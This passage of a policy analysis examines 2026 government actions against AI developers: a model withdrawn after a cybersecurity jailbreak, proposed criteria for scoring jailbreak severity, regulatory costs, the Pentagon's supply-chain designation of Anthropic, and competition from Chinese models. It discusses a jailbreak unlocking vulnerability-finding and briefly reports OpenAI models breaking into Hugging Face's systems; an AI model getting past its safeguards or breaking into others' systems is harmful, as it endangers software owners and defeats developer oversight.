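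Anthropic argued from added risk when it pointed to GPT-5.5 and other models. Sacks argued from total risk when he said that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. Other officials mixed the two. One told Axios that rival models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This argument compares Mythos with what was already available, as an added-risk test should, but it considers the models' full abilities, which Amazon's researchers had not unlocked in Fable 5.

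Added risk is a poor measure when many developers each contribute a little. If ten developers release models one after another, and each model makes break-ins 5% more common, break-ins rise from 100 to 163 a year. Yet each developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

Interchangeable models make this problem worse. If ten equally capable models are on sale, withdrawing one prevents almost nothing because hackers can switch to the other nine, but withdrawing all ten might prevent a great deal. A regulator can deal with this by comparing each new model with the tools available on a fixed date, or by deciding about all similar models together. Anthropic's retests would then lead to a different conclusion, that if GPT-5.5 can do the same as the jailbroken Fable 5, perhaps both need restrictions.

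However, even a joint restriction would achieve little for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, because Kimi K2.7 also found them and no order can recall an open-weight model. Kimi's result is therefore stronger evidence against the order than the result for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI could switch off.

The decision to withdraw a model is much easier when a jailbreak exposes a unique ability. Suppose a jailbreak let Fable 5 combine several vulnerabilities into a complete attack without human help, and no other public model could do the same. Total and added risk would be almost equal, and both would be reasons to withdraw the model until Anthropic had fixed it, even if the jailbreak unlocked nothing else. A narrow jailbreak can be worse than a broad one that unlocks only what other models already offer, so Anthropic's retests support its case more than its repeated point that the bypass was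 narrow.

Officials may also have to decide before anyone knows which kind of jailbreak they face. Suppose testing takes two days, and withdrawing Fable 5 costs Anthropic $7 million a day, in line with the middle estimate of its lost sales. If a serious jailbreak would cause $1 billion of damage in those two days, the $14 million pause is worthwhile when the chance of a serious jailbreak exceeds 1.4%. The damage and testing time are invented, and the calculation leaves out losses to customers and defenders, but it shows that a short pause can make sense even if the reported jailbreak will probably turn out to be harmless.

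Zvi Mowshowitz reaches a similar view in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. He thinks there was no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. He argues that officials need the power to demand this in an emergency and deserve some deference, but that someone has to examine their claims afterwards. The argument for a pause weakens with each day of testing that finds no ability unique to Fable 5, so it supports the first few days of the withdrawal much better than all 18.

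### Would the same standard halt every release?

Anthropic claimed that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases. Whether that is true depends on what the standard was, and the government never published one.

If a single narrow jailbreak is enough to justify withdrawing a model, Anthropic is probably right, since The Decoder agrees that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. That standard would also affect models already on sale.

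However, officials told Axios that their concern was narrower, covering models at or above the level of Mythos, so developers could have kept releasing weaker ones. A restriction at that level would have stopped very few releases in June, but more as competitors caught up, which Anthropic expected within a year. Anthropic's claim was therefore exaggerated for June, but it could have become roughly true for top models once competitors had caught up.

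The standard Sacks described requires developers to fix a serious bypass or take the model down until they do. Developers can meet it, and it would not halt releases as long as the government allowed realistic time for repairs and had a way to separate serious findings from trivial ones. In June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes and did not say how it had judged the severity.

The way the order ended suggests that the government accepted imperfect safeguards. It approved Fable 5 even though the new classifier did not always stop Amazon's technique and Anthropic still said that no model could resist every jailbreak. During the talks, the press had reported that officials were demanding safeguards nobody could bypass, so either those reports were wrong or the officials changed their minds.

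### Four criteria for judging a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that developers and officials had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. When the order ended, Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four criteria, with a higher score meaning more danger. It published no scores for Amazon's finding, but a rough assessment is possible from what is public:

| Criterion | Question | Amazon's finding |
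|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take users beyond existing tools? | Low, because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, though Anthropic gave no results for harder code |
| Breadth | For how many different offensive tasks does it work? | Low to medium, because it might work on many programs but mainly finds vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Medium, because the prompt is simple but the scripts needed several manual steps |
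| Discoverability | How easily can someone obtain the technique? | High, because programmers make this request routinely and the press has published it |

Developers would do better to look at capability gain first, because adding up the scores can understate a serious risk. On a scale from 0 to 3, Amazon's finding might score 0, 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6. A jailbreak that unlocks a unique and devastating attack, but works on few targets and takes specialists weeks to find and use, might score 3, 1, 0 and 0, for a total of 4, although it is plainly more worrying. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the developer can repair it without rushing. If it gives them a lot, the developer can use the other criteria to judge how quickly to act.

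Capability gain also measures added risk, so the proposal has the same weakness when many developers each add a little risk. A jailbreak's score would fall whenever a competitor released a stronger model, even though attackers could do just as much harm with the jailbreak as before. Fixing the comparison date would prevent this, but Anthropic's outline doesn't set one.

On June 30 the proposal was still a draft that Anthropic was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and Anthropic promised more details soon. The draft had no numerical scale, no rule for combining the scores, and no score at which a developer should withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, which would include one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity.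 It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it was setting up a team to monitor such reports around the clock.

The June 2 executive order gave the government until August to create standard benchmarks for the security risks of new models, according to Axios. Officials could use these benchmarks to measure, before a release, how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. They would still need something like Anthropic's criteria to decide how to respond when someone gets past those safeguards after the release.

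## Rules for every developer and orders against one

The June order took Anthropic's best models off the market while its competitors kept selling theirs. A rule covering every developer would have cost Anthropic less, because its customers would have found fewer substitutes. A developer can therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. A government can also hurt a company far more by singling it out than by regulating its whole industry.

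### Why a developer might ask for regulation

Suppose a developer has to spend 60 days on extra tests before selling a new model, which would have added $10 million a day to its revenue. That is about what Fable 5 would have added at Anthropic's third-quarter sales, under the middle assumptions used earlier. The other figures are invented:

| | Only this developer waits | Every developer waits |
|---|---|---|
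| Sales missed during the 60 days | $600 million | $600 million |
| Missed sales that come later anyway | None | $200 million |
| Later sales lost to competitors | $400 million | None |
| Total loss | $1 billion | $400 million |

The developer is $600 million better off under the common rule, so it could sensibly spend heavily on lobbying for it. The same effect explains why developers in Gan's model are far more willing to accept delay under a common rule.

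Who gains most from a rule depends on its design. A two-month pause for all developers preserves the leader's advantage, while a fixed cap on capability helps the developers behind, who can keep improving until they reach it. A developer that already runs the required tests loses almost nothing from a rule that makes its competitors run them too, an effect economists call raising rivals' costs.

Anthropic had wanted the government to have a power much like the one it used against the company. Days before the June letter, Dario Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks (Rozenshtein). Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". When the order ended, Anthropic promised to give the government its frontier models for review before release. The company said it hoped this would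 lead to "systematic rules for the whole industry" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### Do such rules protect large developers?

Critics suspect that large developers want rules because smaller ones can't afford to follow them. This suspicion has some basis, because writing safety reports and hiring auditors costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If that work costs $20 million a year, it takes about 0.04% of Anthropic's likely 2026 revenue but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales.

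Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The exemption protects start-ups, but not mid-sized companies trying to catch up with the leaders. A company just over the threshold would still spend 4% of its revenue on the same work, a hundred times Anthropic's share.

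A mandatory waiting period is harder to make fair. Anthropic could sell Opus 4.8 while it waited for permission to sell Fable 5, but a new developer with a single model would have nothing to sell.

Large developers also don't act like a group protecting a shared advantage. Anthropic endorsed California's bill in September 2025. xAI sued to overturn an AI law in Colorado, and the Justice Department intervened in the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta had still not joined the government's voluntary testing programme in late June 2026, when the White House publicly pressed it to sign. Anthropic's preferred rules would probably hurt its large competitors with different safety practices the most, rather than start-ups below the thresholds.

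A rule can be good even if companies asked for it out of self-interest. Its exemptions, the tests it requires and who judges the results are better guides to its quality than the companies' motives.

### What the rules demand when a model goes on sale

Neither the main American rules nor the EU's AI Act requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, but the AI Act gives regulators a way to remove one afterwards.

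| Rule | What it asks of a developer | Can it stop or delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Nothing compulsory, though developers may offer a model for government review | It can delay a release if the developer takes part, but gives no power to stop one |
| EU AI Act | Documentation for all general-purpose models, plus risk assessment, security and incident reports for the most powerful | No approval in advance, but the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
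| California's law | A published safety framework, a report on each new model and incident reports | Only indirectly, if the developer's own framework forbids the release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No general power to stop a release |
| White House Accord of September 29, 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No, because it is voluntary |

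The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", whom officials help choose. In a staged release, these partners get the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

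According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a draft that the president declined to sign in May allowed 90 days of access, and an early version would have made the review mandatory. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that those three companies signed agreements with CAISI in May, and that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments by then.

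For the model in the example above, a 30-day government review would cost about $300 million if it delayed the model by the full 30 days, but nothing if it took place while the developer was still doing its own tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that 30 days may be too short to find every danger, and that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers stay out.

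### How voluntary is the review?

The order rules out using its review provisions to create a licensing requirement. But another clause preserves every power that agencies already had, including the export powers the Commerce Department used ten days later, so a developer could pass the review, release its model and still receive an export order. The order also gives developers no rights they can enforce in court.

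HSF Kramer says that Anthropic gave the government a preview of the model before its release and worked with officials to reduce its risks, but this didn't prevent the June order. Reviews would be more attractive to developers if a favourable result protected them for a fixed period, unless someone found a new danger.

Refusing a voluntary review may still be riskier than taking part. Suppose the review delays sales by ten days, at a cost of $100 million, and refusing makes an export order more likely. An 18-day order would cost about $183 million, so refusing would make sense unless it raised the chance of an order by at least 55 percentage points. If the order lasted 90 days, an increase of 11 points would be enough to make the review worthwhile. The threat of a long order can therefore make a voluntary review nearly compulsory, even if officials seldom issue one.

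The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that the executive order had in practice created an involuntary approval system, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6. Together, these examples show that officials were willing to intervene at more than one company, but they don't prove that every developer now needs permission.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner calls the arrangement de facto licensing and notes that the public doesn't know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Officials have good reasons to keep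 the cyber tests secret, since attackers could learn from them. Hiding deadlines, eligibility rules and the steps for challenging a decision is harder to justify, because without them outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike.

A real licensing system would probably need authority from Congress, as *Governing AI R&D* (2025) argues. A statute could also set the safeguards against favouritism that Amodei asked for.

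### Europe, the states and the Accord

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

The reporting duty covers only serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that a serious incident means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of certain fundamental-rights duties, or serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, which probably wouldn't count as a serious incident if "property" means only physical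 objects. In that case, a developer might have no duty under this provision to report a break-in by its own model.

California's law relies mainly on disclosure, but it also makes it a violation for a developer not to follow its published safety framework. This gives some legal force to the framework's promises, such as a requirement to have a certain safeguard in place before release. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, or to keep their ambitious voluntary policies separate from their legal ones, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

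The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban and moved closer to California's approach. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury's summary, so these duties may not last.

The White House Accord covers more of a developer's internal decisions than the state laws do, but nobody can enforce it. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), its main terms are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. An auditor might persuade a board to postpone a release, and investors could question a company that ignored its auditor, but the company would still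 make the final decision.

### What does a violation cost?

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's duties, withholding information, denying access to a model or ignoring a request to withdraw one. It gained this power on August 2, 2026, so there has been little time to complete a case.

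For a company with steady sales, 3% of a year's revenue is about 11 days' worth. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the choice of year matters much more than the percentage:

| Year that sets the fine | Revenue | Maximum fine | Equivalent in third-quarter 2026 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $4.6 billion | $138 million | 18 hours |
| 2026, if the fourth quarter matches the third | About $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 8 days |

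The maximum fine based on 2025 revenue would barely exceed the $126 million that Anthropic probably lost during the June suspension. If a developer cared only about money and could avoid such a suspension by breaking the rules, that fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were above 91%. The maximum fine based on 2026 revenue would deter it at a chance of about 8%. The Commission could therefore collect far more from a fast-growing company by deciding the case after the next financial year ends.

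State fines are smaller still. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines for several violations could add up, but the publicity would probably cost a developer more.

Losing access to a market is a much stronger threat than a fine. If the EU supplied 15% of Anthropic's revenue (a hypothetical share), each day without European sales would cost $28 million. The loss would exceed the fine based on 2025 revenue after five days and reach about $10 billion in a year. If a developer refuses the Commission's request to withdraw a model, the penalty is another fine, so the developer could in theory pay and keep selling. But banks, hospitals and public agencies would be reluctant to buy from a company that openly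 defied the regulator.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The US government had already threatened Anthropic with the loss of customers before the June order. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

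Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also said that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law hadn't anticipated. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential to national security.

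Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The department sent formal notices on March 4.

The $200 million agreement was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Hegseth's announcement put far more at risk because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic's computing power and resell Claude, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If they had obeyed the announcement literally, Anthropic could have lost much of its business and the chips it needed to serve its remaining customers. The formal designations were narrower and concerned national security systems and the Pentagon's own contract work.

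### Two courts and two laws

The department had acted under two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
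| Do Anthropic's usage limits count? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | The designation and broader bans were unlawful | The department can keep Claude out of its systems and contract work |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. The department's only written justification was a four-page memo, which cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memo, told Amodei in writing two days after finishing it that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

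The appeals court upheld the other designation two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation, and that the majority thought training restrictions into Claude fit that description, whatever Anthropic's reasons. On retaliation, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

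The courts also disagreed about how far Anthropic could control the military's use of Claude. Lin found that the limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or change a model after delivery. The appeals court worried that Anthropic could train limits into a model before delivery, so that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". These descriptions can both be true, because Anthropic cannot switch off a model on a military network but can decide how the next one behaves. The department tests each new model before using it, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

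The majority's approach is weak because it could cover so many suppliers. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and nobody can fully predict what a model will do. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges at the May hearing in Washington nevertheless suggested that unpredictability and a lack of trust in the supplier might justify the label. If all models are unpredictable, the label would depend on trust in the supplier.

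Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent. She warned that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, when Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

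### Do these orders reward safety or good relations?

The administration's best reply is that it made the same demand of everyone. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract, and Anthropic was the company that refused. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but the military cannot depend on one that reserves control over lawful uses. Unlike Amodei, elected officials answer to voters for military decisions.

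This is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't justify making a company that supplies office software to the Air Force stop using Claude in its own marketing department. All suppliers faced the same demand, but the punishment for the one that refused went well beyond replacing it.

The government's explanation is more plausible for the June order. Amazon's researchers had found a real bypass, and officials lifted the order after Anthropic added a classifier. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so they weren't concerned with Anthropic alone. But Rozenshtein cites a report that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. Hegseth, who didn't issue the order, publicly welcomed it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic.

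Personal relations mattered to some decisions. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his post as head of CAISI after four days and that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic. The June talks also went more smoothly once Amodei took a smaller part in them, though his role had no bearing on how serious the safety problem was.

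Yet the government didn't consistently treat Anthropic as an enemy. In April, while the designation was in force, officials discussed how agencies could use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying it. Lin took this as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. It also suggests that a developer with a valuable enough model can keep working with a government that publicly condemns it.

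The public record therefore doesn't support explaining every order as purely political or purely technical. That uncertainty affects what developers do. If Anthropic believes that a friendly call to an official lowers the risk of an order as much as a stricter classifier does, it will prefer the call, because a call doesn't block any paying customer's request. Published criteria for orders would make safeguards a better investment, as would a requirement to test comparable models whenever the government restricts one.

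Other technology companies may win a few contracts when the government excludes Anthropic, but they also learn that a later order could target them. Many people in the industry took Anthropic's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists a joint supporting brief from four technology trade groups and another from OpenAI and Google employees acting in their personal capacities.

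### The warnings to investors

Anthropic's prospectus lists politics as a business risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights its warning that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation and Amodei's reputation among the risks.

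A prospectus lists almost anything that could go wrong, partly to protect the company from later lawsuits, so its warnings don't show how likely the harm is. Anthropic gave stronger evidence of possible losses in March, when it told the appeals court that the designation could lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case, describing the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

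Orders against one developer are easier for a government to defend than common rules because their cost falls mostly on one company and its customers, while a rule that cost every developer billions would provoke opposition from the whole industry. Despite the designation, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third, although it might have grown faster without it.

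### Can developers agree to slow down?

Developers could try to create a common rule themselves. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

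Altman's promise covers the easiest part of the proposal. Working with evaluators takes staff time and requires a developer to give up some secrecy, but it doesn't stop the developer from training or selling anything. An agreement on pace would require developers to give up more, and it might also be illegal.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to release no stronger model before June, they could keep charging for older models and spend less on new ones, and customers would lose the benefit of competition. An antitrust official would be suspicious of such an agreement because, as the first payoff table shows, two developers earn more when both wait.

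Good intentions might not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI developers could say that the danger from AI is much greater and affects people who never buy a model, but they would still be asking a court to accept the same kind of justification.

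Other forms of cooperation carry less risk. Developers can share information about jailbreaks or agree on how to measure their severity, provided they don't use the discussions to coordinate prices or release dates. Each can announce its own pause, as OpenAI did in August. They can also lobby Congress together for a law that slows all of them, even one imposing a three-month wait that they aren't allowed to agree on privately. The Supreme Court's *Noerr* decision of 1961 protects joint efforts to persuade the government.

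The government can also approve an agreement between competitors. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. Section 708 could help developers adopt limits together, although Hegseth threatened to use the same act to make Anthropic remove its limits.

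## Foreign customers and Chinese competitors

American laws, orders and voluntary agreements mostly do not stop Chinese developers from selling their models abroad. A common argument against restricting US models is therefore that foreign customers will buy Chinese ones instead, which would cost American developers money without making anyone safer. The argument holds only if customers switch, the Chinese models are good enough, the customers do not come back, and their switching makes serious harm more likely.

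The US government evidently worries about foreign sales. The Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in June 2026. Five months later it named 33 industry groups to sell packages of American chips, models and applications abroad, according to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. The groups get priority for export licences and help with federal financing.

### Did customers switch in June?

Some of the best public data on which models people choose comes from OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to hundreds of competing models through one account. Switching models there takes little effort, so any large, sudden shift away from American models should show up quickly in its data.

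Chinese models were popular on OpenRouter well before the June order. ITC.ua's *Китайські ШІ-моделі захопили 61% глобального ринку* (2026) reported that in late February they handled 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens that went through the ten most popular models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that by November 22 they had led for 30 weeks in a row. That lead therefore began in the week ending May 3, almost six weeks before the order, so the order could have widened it but did not create it.

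There is much less data on the suspension itself. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* reports that total usage on OpenRouter rose from 44.6 trillion to 47.1 trillion tokens in the week ending June 15, but that week includes only the first three days without Fable 5. The top three models came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Xiaomi, but older Claude models that the order did not cover were also in the top ten.

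At the start of July the weekly total was still a little over 45 trillion, according to OhmyNews' *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다* (2026), a commentary on OpenRouter's rankings. The total can stay steady while customers move from one model to another. Use of two Chinese models suited to difficult work, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2, was growing by about 30% a week, and some of their new users may have come from Fable 5. But Z.ai had only released GLM 5.2 in June, at about a sixth of the cost of the leading closed American models, so its use would probably have grown quickly anyway.

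Some companies have switched to Chinese models. OhmyNews reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and halved its AI costs, and that Airbnb moved its customer-service system from GPT to Alibaba's Qwen. Both companies are American and wanted cheaper or faster service, so their switches are poor evidence that the order drove foreign customers away.

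Token counts are also a misleading measure of revenue. Anthropic handled only 12% to 13% of OpenRouter's tokens but received more than half of the money spent there. At those shares, the average Claude token brought in about seven times as much as the average token from all other developers combined. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider, as most large companies do.

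Foreign governments mostly responded by asking for better access to American models. Chatham House describes attempts at the G7 to renegotiate a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced systems, and predicts that US allies will compete for places. It notes that some other countries prefer Chinese open models. Evidence that any government changed supplier because of the order is hard to find, so warnings that it would push governments towards China remain predictions.

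Those predictions could still come true slowly. A ministry that fears another cut-off can pay for a domestic model or run an open-weight one on its own servers, but either project takes much longer than 18 days. If it bought a domestic model, American developers would lose business without Chinese developers gaining any.

### How good are the substitutes?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. For customers who don't need the latest abilities, an open-weight model is often good enough and far cheaper. Claude Opus's list price for output was 139 times DeepSeek V4 Flash's.

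Some customers distrust Chinese models for reasons unrelated to ability. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes two October studies of Alibaba's models. Interpretic AI measured how often one model censored its answers to political questions in Chinese. Hirundo found that the security of another model's code depended on which client the instructions named. Both companies publish modified versions of Qwen, so they benefit from drawing attention to its faults. No independent group had repeated either study by November 1.

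Open weights partly solve this problem, because customers can alter the model. Interpretic AI, for example, published a version of Qwen with the censorship removed. Customers can also run the model on their own chips, which helps because Chinese developers are short of computing power and a US rule in November further limited how much they can rent abroad. A German company that downloads Qwen, for example, doesn't have to wait for Alibaba to find spare capacity.

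### A short lag and a long delay

The lag limits how long a developer can protect anyone by withholding a model. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The developer gives it only to vetted defenders, who repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. Attackers get the same ability either when the developer releases the model and someone gets past its safeguards, or when an open-weight competitor catches up, whichever comes first. The repair rate is invented:

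| Months withheld | Flaws left for attackers if open models trail by 4 months | Flaws left if they trail by 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 640 | 640 |
| 4 | 410 | 410 |
| 7 | 410 | 210 |
| 12 | 410 | 210 |

If Chinese competitors are four months behind, withholding the model for a year protects no more software than withholding it for four months, but the developer loses eight more months of sales. The first two months are the most useful, since defenders repair 360 flaws in that time and only 230 in the next two.

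A short delay therefore makes sense if defenders use it well, but repairs were the bottleneck in Project Glasswing. If defenders repaired only 5% of the remaining flaws each month, about 815 would remain after four months. Spending on faster repairs might do more good than a longer delay.

Withholding a model may lengthen the lag, because competitors can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. The four-month average is also a poor guide to any single ability, since a competitor might match a model's hacking skills earlier or later than its general performance.

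### Do customers come back?

OpenRouter's figures show usage moving in both directions. Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, doubled its weekly usage in the week ending October 11, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. In the week to November 22, usage of Chinese models fell 6.7% while the platform's total rose 8.2%. Programmers who leave for a better or cheaper model evidently return when relative quality or prices change.

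But price alone does not explain why customers stay with Chinese models. DeepSeek significantly raised the API prices of its newest flagship models in mid-August and still led the ranking in October. Companies that run a model themselves have more reason to stay because they have bought or rented chips for it and may have retrained it on their own data. A long or repeated suspension would give more companies time to get chips and retrain a model than the 18 days in June did.

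China also earns less from the switch than the token figures suggest. OhmyNews points out that when someone abroad uses DeepSeek or GLM, the model usually runs on another company's servers, and that company keeps the payment. Z.ai offers its models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If an AWS customer switches from Claude to GLM, Anthropic loses a sale, but Amazon, also an American company, still gets paid.

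### Does switching make the world less safe?

Open-weight models help attackers. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that CrowdStrike researchers found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Attackers can change such a model's settings and run it privately, where no developer can watch for misuse or close their accounts.

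But those hackers could use DeepSeek whether or not Fable 5 was on sale, and attackers gain nothing when an accountant in Lyon moves from Claude to Qwen. The harm is more direct when a defender switches, because a hospital that loses access to the best tool for finding security flaws may leave some unrepaired. This is a reason to keep foreign defenders on the list of approved users, but not to remove every restriction.

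Over time, a large shift would also leave American developers with less money for safety research and fewer customers whose use they can monitor, and governments would depend more on software from a rival power. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them, and their size depends on how careful Chinese developers are compared with American ones.

Some Chinese developers have become more careful about cyberattacks. On October 24 Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro with reduced hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Alibaba also reduced their models' hacking abilities, and that Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August. These limits are harder to enforce than Anthropic's, because Moonshot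 still planned to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and anyone who downloads them can try to train the missing abilities back in.

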